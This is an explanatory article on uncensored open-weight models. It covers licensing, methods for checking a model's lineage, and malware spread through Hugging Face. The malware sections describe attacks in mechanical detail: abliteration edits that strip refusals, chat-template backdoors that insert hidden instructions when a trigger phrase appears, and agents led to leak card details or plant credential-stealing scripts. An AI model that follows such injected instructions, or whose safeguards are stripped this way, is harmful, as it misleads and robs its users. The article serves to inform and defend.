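Licences require only a little of the missing information. Young checked the licences of the models he had altered. Most are under Apache-2.0, which doesn't restrict use and lets anyone redistribute a modified version if they include a copy of the licence and a notice that they changed it. The Mistral Research Licence also requires a prominent notice of modification, and limits altered versions to research. Meta's Llama 3 licence goes further on lineage by requiring the name of any distributed model built with Llama 3 to begin with "Llama 3".

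None of these licences requires the maker to give the base model's exact revision or explain how they removed the refusals. A maker can comply fully with Apache-2.0 by stating that they modified the files, and still leave readers unable to check anything else.

The terms for Gemma 2 are stricter. They allow altered versions, but incorporate a policy against "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". They don't define a safety filter, so it's unclear whether a trained habit of refusing counts as one. Young thought it might and made his five versions private, though his cautious reading isn't a legal ruling. Google released the newer Gemma-4-31B under Apache-2.0, so altering that model in the same way doesn't raise this problem.

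The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them, and a person who modifies someone else's model can become a provider. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for the computing power used in the modification, at a third of that used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ operations. Someone who exceeds the threshold has to document only their modification.

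Abliteration uses far less computation than this. The longest of Young's timed searches on the larger models took about 96 minutes on one GPU, thousands of times less computation than even the substitute threshold. Fine-tuning on a small dataset would normally fall well below that threshold too. The Act also exempts most models with free and open-source licences from the duty to prepare technical documentation. Under these guidelines, a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals would ordinarily have no duty as a model provider to document the change.

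Even if a company crossed the threshold, much of its required documentation would go to regulators and to businesses that build on the model. The public would get a summary of the training data, which would help little in checking a weight edit.

### Reasons to disclose less

Makers of uncensored models may have good reasons to leave things out, most obviously legal exposure. A model card that names Gemma 2 as the base is evidence of a possible breach of its terms. A producer is harder to catch if they invent a name and leave the base-model field blank. Strict terms can therefore discourage the honest documentation that would help users. Young's solution was to describe the models and withhold the weights, but this won't appeal to someone whose aim is to distribute them.

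A maker might also fear harassment from people who object to uncensored models or from users who want more of them. This fear is a good reason to use a pseudonym, but not to hide the base model, the method or the test results.

A company that has spent months developing a better edit may withhold the method to keep competitors from copying it. It could still name the base revision, list the parts of the model it changed, and publish its test prompts and file hashes. Readers could then verify the lineage and test the model's behaviour. But they couldn't rebuild the model, which is the most direct way to confirm that the company made the changes it claimed and no others.

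The strongest argument for secrecy is that a full record makes refusal removal easier to repeat. This argument applies best to new methods and to models that nobody has yet uncensored, as Young recognised when he treated OLMo-2-32B differently from the rest. It is much weaker for a standard edit made with a free automated tool, since anyone can repeat the edit by running the tool.

Much of a provenance record doesn't help someone remove a model's refusals. The base revision, file hashes, weight precision and names of the altered matrices help a reader compare two models, but they don't explain how to calculate the edit. A maker worried about misuse could publish these details and keep the edit's settings private. If an upload includes none of these details, readers have to work out its lineage from the weights.

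## Testing whether a model comes from the base it names

Anyone who can download both an uncensored model and its stated base can subtract one from the other. A language model stores its weights in hundreds of matrices, and for each of them the weight difference is

D = W(derivative) − W(base)

D is the difference between a weight matrix in the model and the same matrix in its stated base. When the base is correct, D is all zeros for any matrix the maker didn't change. If the stated base is wrong, D is usually about as large as the weights, because separately trained models have unrelated numbers in the same positions. The comparison requires the right revision of the base, and both models must have the same architecture.

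### The shape of a refusal edit

D can also help a reader judge the maker's account of the change. Abliteration in its simplest form stops the edited matrices from writing anything along the refusal direction, the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing. Whatever the input, the edit removes only a multiple of that direction, so every column of D is a multiple of the same column, which means D has rank one. Young notes that an edit like this leaves most of the matrix untouched, which is true of the directions the matrix can write in. But nearly every individual number may shift slightly, so counting the changed numbers wouldn't reveal the pattern.

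Fine-tuning usually spreads the change more widely, because each training example changes the weights differently. After thousands of examples, no single column can describe the combined change.

Suppose a matrix in the base has only four weights, and two people publish derivatives, A and B.

| | Base | A | D for A | B | D for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 5, 3 | 7, 7 | 2, 4 | 7, 7 | 2, 4 |
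| Bottom row | 4, 6 | 5, 8 | 1, 2 | 5, 9 | 1, 3 |

In the D for A, the second column (4 over 2) is twice the first (2 over 1), so the matrix has rank one, which fits a claim that the maker removed a single direction. In the D for B, the second column (4 over 3) is not a multiple of the first (2 over 1), so the matrix has rank two, and B's maker must have changed something else as well. The rank doesn't show what else changed, because this D would have rank one if its bottom-right number were 2 or if its top-right number were 6.

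If A's maker claims to have removed the same direction throughout the model, a reader can also check that the columns of D for each of the other edited matrices are multiples of the column (2, 1). Real matrices have thousands of rows and columns, so checkers use the singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that splits D into independent patterns and gives the strength of each. A single-direction edit should produce one strong pattern and almost nothing else.

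### Honest failures and dishonest passes

Some remainder is always left because software rounds the edited weights when it saves them. The rounding errors follow no pattern, so D can technically have full rank even when a 16-bit model is accurately described. The checker has to decide how weak the other patterns must be to count as noise, and a small deliberate change could fall below that limit.

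Quantisation makes this much worse. In a simplified 4-bit scheme, sixteen evenly spaced values might cover the range from −0.08 to 0.08, so rounding errors could reach about 0.005. An edit that changes a weight by 0.001 would usually vanish, but occasionally it would push the weight a whole step to the next value. A reader who has only a GGUF can convert the stated base in the same way, and the matrices the maker didn't edit should then match exactly. But the reader needs to know the repackager's software version and settings, and even then can't recover the fine structure of the edit.

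Many honest edits also don't fit the simple pattern. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) mentions newer forms of abliteration that remove several directions, or a different one in each layer. With one direction per layer, each D still has rank one, but the columns no longer match across the model. Such edits may become more common as developers build defences. *INSEP* (2026), which describes one such defence, says that refusal depends on a single direction only "to first order" and that some earlier defences train models to keep refusing after that direction is removed. Anyone who uncensors a defended model has to change more, even if they describe the edit honestly on the model card.

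A model with a false description can also pass this test. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the direction in A's example is related to refusal, and a rank-one change could just as well add an unwanted response. Some ordinary fine-tuning also produces a low-rank change, because adapters often restrict the change to a few patterns to save memory.

Checkers can therefore examine how the edit changed the model's activations. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) compares how strongly models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In an abliterated Llama 3.1 8B whose card describes the standard method, the separation score at one layer fell from 5.67 to 2.42. DarkIdol, an uncensored fine-tune of the same base, kept both the separation and the original direction. This comparison helps distinguish abliteration from fine-tuning, but the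 difference is less clear in some models. In an abliterated Gemma, the score fell only from 4.70 to 4.01.

The audit in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* combines measures of activity and of the weight difference because they fail in different cases. The activity measure misses edits that remove several directions, while the weight measure wrongly flags harmless low-rank changes. Together they reach an AUC of 0.95, meaning that the audit ranks a randomly chosen altered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one 95% of the time. On model families not used to calibrate the audit, its accuracy, averaged over altered and unaltered models, was 89%. That is good enough to choose which models to examine more closely, but not to accuse a maker of lying.

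### Independence tests

A large D doesn't prove that two models are unrelated, since heavy fine-tuning can also change the weights a lot. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a more careful test of whether two models began training from separate random weights.

Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, and their order has no effect on the output, so unit 1 in one model has no particular reason to resemble unit 1 in a separately trained model. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, each unit pairs with the unit in the same position. Otherwise, the pairing looks random. The test's p-value is the probability that unrelated models would produce a pairing at least this close to the original order.

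Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for a standard 64-bit number to represent. One of the models, Llemma, was derived from Llama 2 by training on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. Abliteration changes a model far less than this. The team also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, and the test did not identify them as related.

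Zhu and colleagues tested Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral AI, and confirmed that it descends from Llama 2 70B. The same test found no link between Llama 2 70B and the later Llama 3.1 70B, despite their shared name and developer.

Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle its hidden units after altering it. The model would answer exactly as before, but the simple test would fail, and so would subtraction. Zhu and colleagues' second test still works after such a shuffle. Each hidden unit receives two separate signals, and any shuffle that keeps the model working has to move both together. The test therefore matches units between the two models once by each signal and checks whether the two matchings agree. It still identified a Llama 2 derivative after the team retrained any one of its 32 main processing blocks from scratch.

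This version can also compare models of different sizes. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to make each layer of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, so it might help trace the source of each layer in merges that take whole layers from several models. Its results aren't mathematically exact p-values, but they behaved much like them on 141 unrelated pairs of models.

Other researchers condense the weights into a fingerprint, a short summary that should survive later changes. It arises naturally in training, unlike a watermark, which a developer adds on purpose. *SELF* (2025) describes a fingerprint tested against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. Even after enough fine-tuning to damage the model badly, the fingerprint stayed close to the original's. But in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), one older weight fingerprint lost almost all similarity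 after pruning, which removes parts of a model to shrink it. Another handled quantisation well on most models but was unstable on OLMo-2-7B. The quantisation result matters more here because people often quantise uncensored models.

### From pairs to family trees

Two uncensored versions of the same base will look related in any of these tests, although neither was made from the other. A reader may want to know how closely two models are related and which came first.

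Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, distinguish three kinds of model pairs: those with separate origins, those from the same series, such as the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, and those with a shared base. They measure the overall size of the weights in each layer and compare how it changes from layer to layer in the two models. On over 110 pairs, this separated the groups more clearly than three earlier weight tests, which had trouble telling models in the same series from unrelated ones. But the earlier tests did give high scores to models with a shared base, the relationship that matters most when checking the base named on a model card. Their second measure detects finer differences between models with a shared base, such as the amount of training data.

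*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* describes a method for reconstructing a model family tree from a collection of weights. For each pair of models, the method estimates whether one is the direct parent of the other, and which is the parent. It then chooses the set of parent-to-child links that connects the collection with the lowest total score, called a directed minimal spanning tree. The method reconstructed complex trees in the paper's experiments.

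But a tree gives each model only one parent, so it can't properly represent a merge. It also can't include a model that nobody has kept. If a producer has deleted the original of an uncensored model, the method may attach the surviving copies to the official release or to each other, and the tree will still look complete.

### Testing from answers alone

A reader can't run any of these tests on a hosted model, because the operator keeps the weights private. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) introduces a test that uses only the model's answers. It relies on a fine-tuned model's tendency to keep choosing the same next token as its parent.

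1. The tester draws short random prompts and avoids any with an obvious continuation. Almost every model would follow "To be or not to" with "be", so agreement there is poor evidence of descent.
2. The tester gives the prompts to the suspect model and the claimed parent and compares the first token of each answer. The agreement rate is the share of prompts on which the two tokens match.
3. The tester measures the suspect's agreement with several control models, which have abilities similar to the claimed parent's but are not ancestors of the suspect. Their rates show how often unrelated models agree anyway.
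4. For each control, the tester calculates a p-value for the hypothesis that the parent agrees with the suspect no more often than the control does.
5. The tester corrects for making several comparisons, since each one is another chance of a fluke. With ten controls and an overall error limit of 5%, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.5%, the next no more than about 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. The claimed parent has to beat every control.

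Suppose the suspect agrees with its claimed parent on 62% of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest of ten controls on 41% of a separate 1,000. (Nikolić and colleagues use the same prompts for every model, but separate sets make the two rates independent, which simplifies the arithmetic.) If the true rates were equal, the best estimate of both would be 51.5%, and two samples of this size would typically differ by about 2.2 percentage points. The observed gap of 21 points is 9.4 times as large, which gives a p-value of about 3 in 10²¹. The other controls are further behind, so the claimed parent passes. If the closest control had reached 59%, the p-value would have been about 8.5%, and the parent would have failed even though its own agreement rate was still 62%.

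Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on over 600 models from Hugging Face, none with more than 4 billion weights. When the tester had to pick the parent from a list, using 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents the test identified were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true parent–child pairs. When the tester started from one named candidate, as a reader of a model card would, nearly all positive results were correct and the test found about as many true pairs.

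The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, the share of correct identifications fell to 55% in a set of general-purpose models, and below 10% in a more varied set. The controls for a coding model need to include other coding models, because it will resemble any of them more than it resembles a general chatbot. Using more prompts can also reduce accuracy, because the test starts to detect weak similarities unrelated to descent.

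A more basic objection is that separately trained models can behave more alike than real relatives if their training data is similar, as Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its next-token predictions differ more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models do. The tiny p-value in the invented case therefore rules out luck but not similar training data. Uncensored models are probably an easier case, because abliteration changes a model much less than CodeLlama's extra training did.

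### Questions, prompts and training order

Later tests use more carefully chosen evidence. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the source model confidently gets wrong. The source model picks the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered, and unrelated models rarely pick it. A shared unusual mistake is better evidence of descent than a shared correct answer. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars trace the lineage of texts through the variants they inherit.

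*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses about 300 prompts, each constructed so that the base model is only slightly more likely to produce one particular word than another. Derivatives tend to keep these small differences, which unrelated models would not be expected to share. The team tested 463 models that had been trained further and 230 that had been quantised. The quantised models were all in GGUF, so the results apply fairly directly to the files that most users of uncensored models have. The further-trained derivatives that the test missed had typically lost a lot of general ability.

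Kuditipudi and colleagues test for the effect of training order. Models predict later training examples slightly better than earlier ones, and a derivative should show the same pattern on its base's training data. If the developer shuffled that data at random, an independent model can show the pattern only by chance, however similar its own data was. This answers the objection to comparing outputs, but the tester needs the training data in its original order. Most developers of open-weight models don't publish the data in this form, although they could run the test themselves or disclose the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

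| Test | Needs from the base | Needs from the suspect | Reported accuracy | Deliberate evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Token probabilities | Text answers | Finds 87.8% of related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1% | Not tested |
| Hu and colleagues | Full weights | Token probabilities, or many repeated answers | Finds 81–98% of derivatives, with at most 1.5% false alarms | Works if the attacker has the prompts and word pairs, and mostly fails if they know only the general method |
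| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Training data in order | Token probabilities, or estimates from answers | P-value of at most 1 in 100 million for all but six of over 40 fine-tunes | No dedicated attack, but the three weakest results came from badly degraded models |

These figures can't be used to rank the tests, because each team chose its own models and conditions. But Zhang and colleagues also ran the two earlier output tests on their own 770 pairs. Their test, Stemma, had an AUC of 0.967, while Nikolić and colleagues' had 0.556 and Hu and colleagues' 0.516, hardly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The earlier tests scored low partly because the team gave many base models plain text but queried the suspects through a chat template. When every model received plain text, Nikolić and colleagues' test reached 0.988, compared with Stemma's 0.965, though Stemma still found the most relatives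 when few false alarms were allowed. A hosted chatbot normally puts a user's words into a template, so the first comparison is probably closer to what an outsider would face.

The tests also differ in which models they count as derived from a source. Zhang and colleagues include models trained to imitate the source's answers. Zhu and colleagues treat such a model as independent if its training started from its own random weights. Both definitions are reasonable, but only the second fits a model card that names a base whose weights the maker altered.

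The evidence is weakest on evasion. Zhang and colleagues draw their questions mainly from one public set, and they admit that an attacker could train a model to answer that set differently. They advise against attributing a model to anyone based on a score alone.

A mismatch doesn't have to mean fraud, either. Researchers had commonly used Pythia-2.8b-deduped to study how training works. According to its documentation, the model learned from a dataset without duplicates, but Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that its developers had trained it on the version with duplicates.

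### Descent and safety

These lineage tests detect what a derivative has inherited, so a good test must be insensitive to most later changes. Zhu and colleagues' test still identifies Llama 2 as the base of Llemma after training on 750 billion more tokens. It would presumably do so even if some of those tokens had taught the model to leak passwords. A test can therefore correctly confirm that a model descends from Llama 2 without revealing that someone has added a backdoor. Most uncensored models pass through many hands, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such models are more exposed to a single person adding harmful behaviour.

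The weight difference is more informative because it contains every change to the weights, and researchers also use it to look for backdoors. But it doesn't show how those changes will affect the model's behaviour. In Fafuła's decision tests, abliteration made Gemma less confident in its choices and Qwen more confident. A user who had confirmed both the base and the method would still not have known whether their model had become more or less confident.

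## Malware in the files that travel with the weights

Lineage tests compare weights or answers, so a download can pass every test and still contain a program that steals passwords. Attackers have used three routes. They can supply code that runs when someone loads a model file or starts a script from its repository. They can alter the chat template to insert instructions the user never sees. Or they can store a program in a part of the model file that ordinary software ignores.

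Attacks vary a lot in how much has to happen before they cause harm. Some need an agent, a program that lets a model act for its user, for instance by running commands or filling in web forms.

| Route | What must happen before harm occurs | Exposed formats |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a pickle | Someone loads the file | PyTorch files and others that use pickle |
| Code in a bundled script | Someone runs the script, or allows the loading software to run it | Any, since the script is a separate file |
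| Instructions added by a chat template | Someone chats with the model, the model obeys, and a person or an agent acts on the output | Any with a chat template, including GGUF and safetensors |
| A program in an unused part of the file | Something else extracts the program and starts it | Mainly GGUF |

Avoiding pickle removes the risk of code that runs when a pickle file is loaded, and choosing safetensors also removes most of the risk of malware hidden in the file. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that a GGUF file's header states where the weights are, and that software ignores anything after them. The safetensors loader rejects a file unless the weights fill it exactly. Düzgün also mentions EvilModel, a 2021 study that hid malware in the least significant digits of the weights. A safetensors file could presumably hold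 that too, but something would still have to extract the malware.

### Code that runs when someone loads a model

Python carries out a pickle's instructions as it loads the file, so a user only has to load a malicious pickle to run the attacker's code. The security company Rapid7 found attackers using pickled models on Hugging Face to deliver remote access trojans, programs that let someone else control the victim's computer.

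Hugging Face scans pickles, but attackers have got past the scanner. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands. Their maker had deliberately broken the pickles partway through. Python runs the instructions in order, so the malicious ones ran before it reached the fault. The scanner reported an error at that point but didn't warn about the dangerous functions before it. Screenshots of the repositories suggest that nobody noticed for more than eight months. Hugging Face then removed the models and improved the scanner.

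Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs, which found the two models, thought they looked like a test of a new technique. Their maker had compressed them in an unusual format that PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open, so they would be a poor way to attack ordinary users. Even if they were a test, they could harm strangers by opening their computers to outside commands.

A cruder case followed in March 2026. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a repository that was labeled as a Qwen2 language model but held only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle. The smallest real Qwen2 model is roughly a gigabyte, so anyone who checked the file size could have seen that something was wrong. People or automated programs still downloaded it 108 times in three days. Every scanner on Hugging Face had either returned "No issue" or not yet examined the file, so a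 missing warning can just mean that a scan is still queued.

Most people who want an uncensored model don't need a pickle file, since GGUF and safetensors versions are easy to find. Loading a GGUF file is normally safe, but there has been one serious exception. GGUF chat templates are written in Jinja2, which can run Python code unless the software restricts it. Older versions of llama-cpp-python, a popular program, didn't restrict it, so loading a malicious GGUF file was enough to run an attacker's code. According to the security company JFrog, versions 0.2.72 and later are not vulnerable, and neither is other GGUF software such as Ollama.

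Scripts bundled with a model can be dangerous whatever format the weights are in. Hugging Face's standard loading library runs a repository's own Python code only if the user sets an option to trust it. An abliterated version of an ordinary Llama or Qwen model shouldn't need custom code, because abliteration doesn't change the model's architecture. If the uncensored version includes a script that its base model doesn't have, the user should find out why before running it.

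### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. On May 7, the security company HiddenLayer discovered that a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter was using the model's name to spread malware. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository's model card copied OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. It differed in one place, where it told users to download the repository and run a script.

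The script printed fake training output to look like an ordinary loader. It then fetched a command from a public website and ran it out of sight. On Windows this installed a program that collected browser passwords, login cookies, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Linux and macOS the attempt failed without an error message.

The part of the script that fetched the command had a name suggesting that it verified checksums, so someone skimming the code might have taken it for a safety check. Because the command was on another website, the attackers could also change what the script installed without editing the repository, and comparing file hashes from different days would not have revealed the change.

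The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. The evidence is stronger for the likes, since 657 of the 667 accounts had names that fitted one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The evidence for the downloads is indirect, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many people ran the script.

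Some of the same accounts followed anthfu, an account that had uploaded six repositories on April 24. All six contained a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address. One repository was called supergemma4-26b-uncensored-gguf-v2, and others used the names of DeepSeek and Qwen models. HiddenLayer identified the script as the malicious part and reported no problems with any weights, so someone who loaded only a GGUF file from one of these repositories would probably have avoided infection.

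Hugging Face disabled access to the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter repository (The Hacker News, *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face*, 2026).

Nearly everything on the fake card was true of OpenAI's model, so checking its claims about architecture or test scores would not have revealed the malware, which was in a file the card didn't describe. A convincing card doesn't establish who made the model, because it can be copied. The account name would have exposed the fake, since OpenAI's repository is openai/privacy-filter. An uncensored model rarely has an official page to check against, so the user has to find the account of the person who removed the refusals.

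Popularity is easy to fake on other sites too. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign from late November 2026 in which accounts exchanged some 340,000 GitHub stars, about 200 per repository. Researchers at JFrog traced 3,501 related pages on Hugging Face to 175 accounts, most of them registered the year before. The pages mainly advertised game cheats, not models, but they suggest that an account's age is also weak evidence of legitimacy if the account has been inactive since registration.

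### Backdoors in chat templates

In July 2025, Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described instructions hidden in GGUF templates. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* calls templates a quieter and easier place to hide influence than training, since the attacker doesn't have to retrain the model. Two of Pillar's researchers then worked with colleagues at Fujitsu to measure how well such attacks work. Both companies have a stake in the subject, but Fogel and colleagues describe the experiments in enough detail for readers to judge them separately from that interest.

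An attacker takes a legitimate GGUF, changes only the chat template and republishes the file. At every request, the altered template checks whether the latest message contains a trigger, which can be an ordinary phrase. If so, it adds an instruction at the start of the prompt, where the model is trained to follow the operator's instructions. The user sees only their own message and the reply.

Let T be the original template, T′ the altered one, and m any conversation whose latest message doesn't contain the trigger. Then

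T′(m) = T(m)

Unless a prompt contains the trigger, the model receives the same text from both templates. Someone could therefore test the altered model with a million prompts that lack the trigger and find nothing wrong.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions, using the clean or the altered template, with or without the trigger, which was a polite request for a precise answer. The hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers. With both the altered template and the trigger, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. With either one alone, it stayed within about two percentage points of normal.

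The errors were hard to spot because the wrong answers were as fluent as the correct ones. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, a model with the clean template correctly answered "a priest", but with the backdoor active it answered "a medical doctor". Accuracy fell in every model family tested, to an average of 9% for Llama models and 25% for Qwen models.

In a second test, the hidden instruction told the models to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The models never did so without the backdoor and its trigger. With both, they included the address openly in 90% of answers, inside a hidden comment in 81%, and in encoded form in 67%.

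The team also ran three of the models on four inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its answers: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates differed by less than 5% on average, which makes sense because the template adds its instruction before the engine starts generating. Switching engines therefore doesn't protect users if both engines use the template in the file.

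Agents can do more damage than a chatbot that gives wrong answers. Fogel and colleagues ran 3,868 episodes on two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, using three models. In AgentDojo, the backdoor achieved the attacker's goal in 69% of triggered episodes with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Qwen3-8B's lower rate is not very reassuring, because the model usually failed to carry out the attack by concentrating on the user's task or running out of room to reason, not by refusing.

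Results varied more on the second benchmark. Mistral-8B used the attacker's tool in 83% of triggered episodes, while gpt-oss-20b used it in only 34% and chose it 17% of the time even without an attack.

Three of the four defences the benchmarks offered had little or no effect on the backdoor. The fourth cut Mistral-8B's rate from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the model from completing any ordinary task. Fogel and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they say that the backdoor bypassed every defence. All four defences try to protect a model from hostile text in messages, web pages or tool descriptions, but the template places the backdoor's instruction among the operator's own.

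Two demonstrations used real agent software. In all four triggered trials, a shopping agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the attackers' server, then completed the purchase normally. In five trials with a coding agent, an ordinary request from the developer caused the agent to add a hidden script to the web application it was building. The script stole login data from anyone who opened the finished application, including people who had never downloaded a model. With so few trials, the results show that such attacks are possible but are weak evidence of how often they would succeed.

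Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several of their altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The site's scans flagged none of them, and the team provides a screenshot showing this for one model. The scans check for known malware, unsafe pickles and dangerous model files, but an altered template is text with ordinary program logic. Before publishing, the team informed Hugging Face and the company behind LM Studio, a program for running models at home. Neither company committed to a fix.

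### The Malspark case

In November 2026 Düzgün, who publishes under the name Malspark, found attackers using poisoned templates on Hugging Face. On November 26 he scanned all 3,273,389 of its public model repositories, of which 226,310 contained GGUF files, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). Five repositories were malicious, and all five advertised uncensored models.

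| Repository | Downloads by November 27 | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mir2k/Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF | 1,488 | A trojan after the weights, with a template that helps to start it |
| Mir2k/Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored-GGUF | 458 | The same |
| timdedid/qwen3.8-cyber-uncensored, timdedid/qwen3-cyber-UNCENSORED and timdedid/qwen3-cyber-UNCENSORED-2 | 482 in total | A template aimed at agents |

The downloads total 2,428. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the breakdown and reports no known link between either account and an established group of attackers.

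The most downloaded model used the name of huihui-ai, the producer whose models were by far the most copied in the 10a Labs study. Repackagers normally keep the producer's name in the title, so the model looked like an ordinary conversion. Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models expected soon, such as Qwen4-27B, probably to appear in search results as soon as the real models came out.

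Both Mir2k models contained a Windows trojan, stored after the weights in a part of the file that loading software doesn't read. The altered template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. If the user copied and ran this command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. Loading the model or chatting with it didn't start the trojan. The trojan could steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency.

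ThreatRoundup says that Mir2k created all 14 repositories on November 22. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) and Faisal date the model files to November 22 and 24. Both accounts can be right if Mir2k created the two repositories together and added the files to the second one two days later.

A more important disagreement is over whether those first files contained the trojan. 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a report for the Hong Kong news site HK01, says the files were completely clean at first. But Cornelißen and ThreatRoundup both report that the trojan was there from the start and only the template was clean. Mir2k replaced the templates twice within about nine hours on November 26. Anyone who downloaded a model before then has the trojan on their disk, but not the template that would prompt them to start it.

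Because of this delay, inspecting a repository once does not protect users who download from it later. Someone could have read the template on November 25, found it harmless, and downloaded a dangerous version two days later. Cornelißen therefore advises users to record the exact revision and file hash they checked, and to repeat the check for every new version.

If a message included the words "What is", the timdedid models' template added a fake system instruction telling any agent able to run commands to download and run a script. The models contained no hidden program, so the attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the user had given the agent permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, and its purpose is unknown. Fogel and colleagues used larger models in their agent benchmarks, so the success rates they measured give little idea of how often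 this attack would have worked on the timdedid models, which had only 1.7 billion weights.

According to ThreatRoundup, the three timdedid models were identical byte for byte, so anyone who compared their hashes would have found one model under three names. One of those names also falsely identified the model as Qwen3.8, when the file held a version of the much older Qwen3. In this rare case, a routine provenance check would have given users reason to be suspicious even if they never looked for malware.

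All five repositories were still online on November 27. Faisal reported the next day that Hugging Face had disabled them for breaching its content policy, and Cornelißen confirmed this through the site's API on November 29. HK01 dates the removal to November 29, but Faisal had reported it the day before.

Removal from Hugging Face didn't affect Ollama, where a timdedid model was still available on November 29, with 173 downloads. Without downloading the model, Cornelißen compared its hash with Düzgün's list and found that it matched one of the malicious files.

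### How many people and models were affected

Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 victims in his headline, but notes in the text that the number of downloads isn't the number of people. To be infected, users of these models would also have had to run the suspicious command or give an agent permission to run commands. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

Faisal calls 2,428 an upper bound on the number of people affected, but the number could be higher. The Hugging Face total had reached 2,807 by November 28, although some of the later downloads may have come from researchers. That total also leaves out the copies on Ollama and any files that users passed on directly.

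Düzgün's count of five compromised models covers only public repositories on one site and models that were still online on the day of the scan. The scan examined the chat templates and looked for hidden data in the files, but it didn't test for backdoors in the weights, so a model that passed could still contain one.

The number also depends on what counts as malicious. *Canary*, a self-published audit of 185,000 GGUF models, reports 24 malicious templates and no false positives. Its definition includes any template that secretly changes what a model writes, for example by suppressing content, which may explain why it found more. The scanner's developers also judged its results, so the claim of no false positives needs an outside check.

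Taken at face value, Düzgün's result means that about one in 45,000 GGUF repositories was malicious. The rate among uncensored models must be higher, since all five malicious repositories held uncensored models. 10a Labs had counted 11,635 originals and compressed copies by March, which gives a very rough upper estimate of one in 2,300 for the kinds of malware that Düzgün could detect. Cornelißen stresses that an uncensored model isn't automatically harmful. However, its user has to trust the person who altered it as well as the original developer.

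### Scanning the files

According to Cornelißen, Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. Even a 4-bit GGUF of a model with 9 billion weights is more than twice that size, so the scan would skip it. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live Mir2k files. One reason may be that Mir2k had compressed one copy of the trojan and appended half a megabyte of filler to the other.

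Checking the file's length works better. The header of a GGUF file records where each block of weights begins and how large it is, so a scanner can calculate where the last one ends. If the weights end at byte 5,000,000,000 and the file is 5,011,470,000 bytes long, 11.47 million bytes are unaccounted for, which is about the size of the Mir2k trojan. There is no obvious reason for a normal conversion to leave that much data there. The check also works on a compressed program, since it still takes up space.

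Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, looks for such data and for suspicious templates without running anything. It can also build a clean file with the same weights. The clean file has a new hash, which won't match any hash the publisher listed, so the user should record both hashes. The tool's public repository dates only from November 27. Cornelißen, who hadn't tested the tool, recommends reading the code first and running it in isolation.

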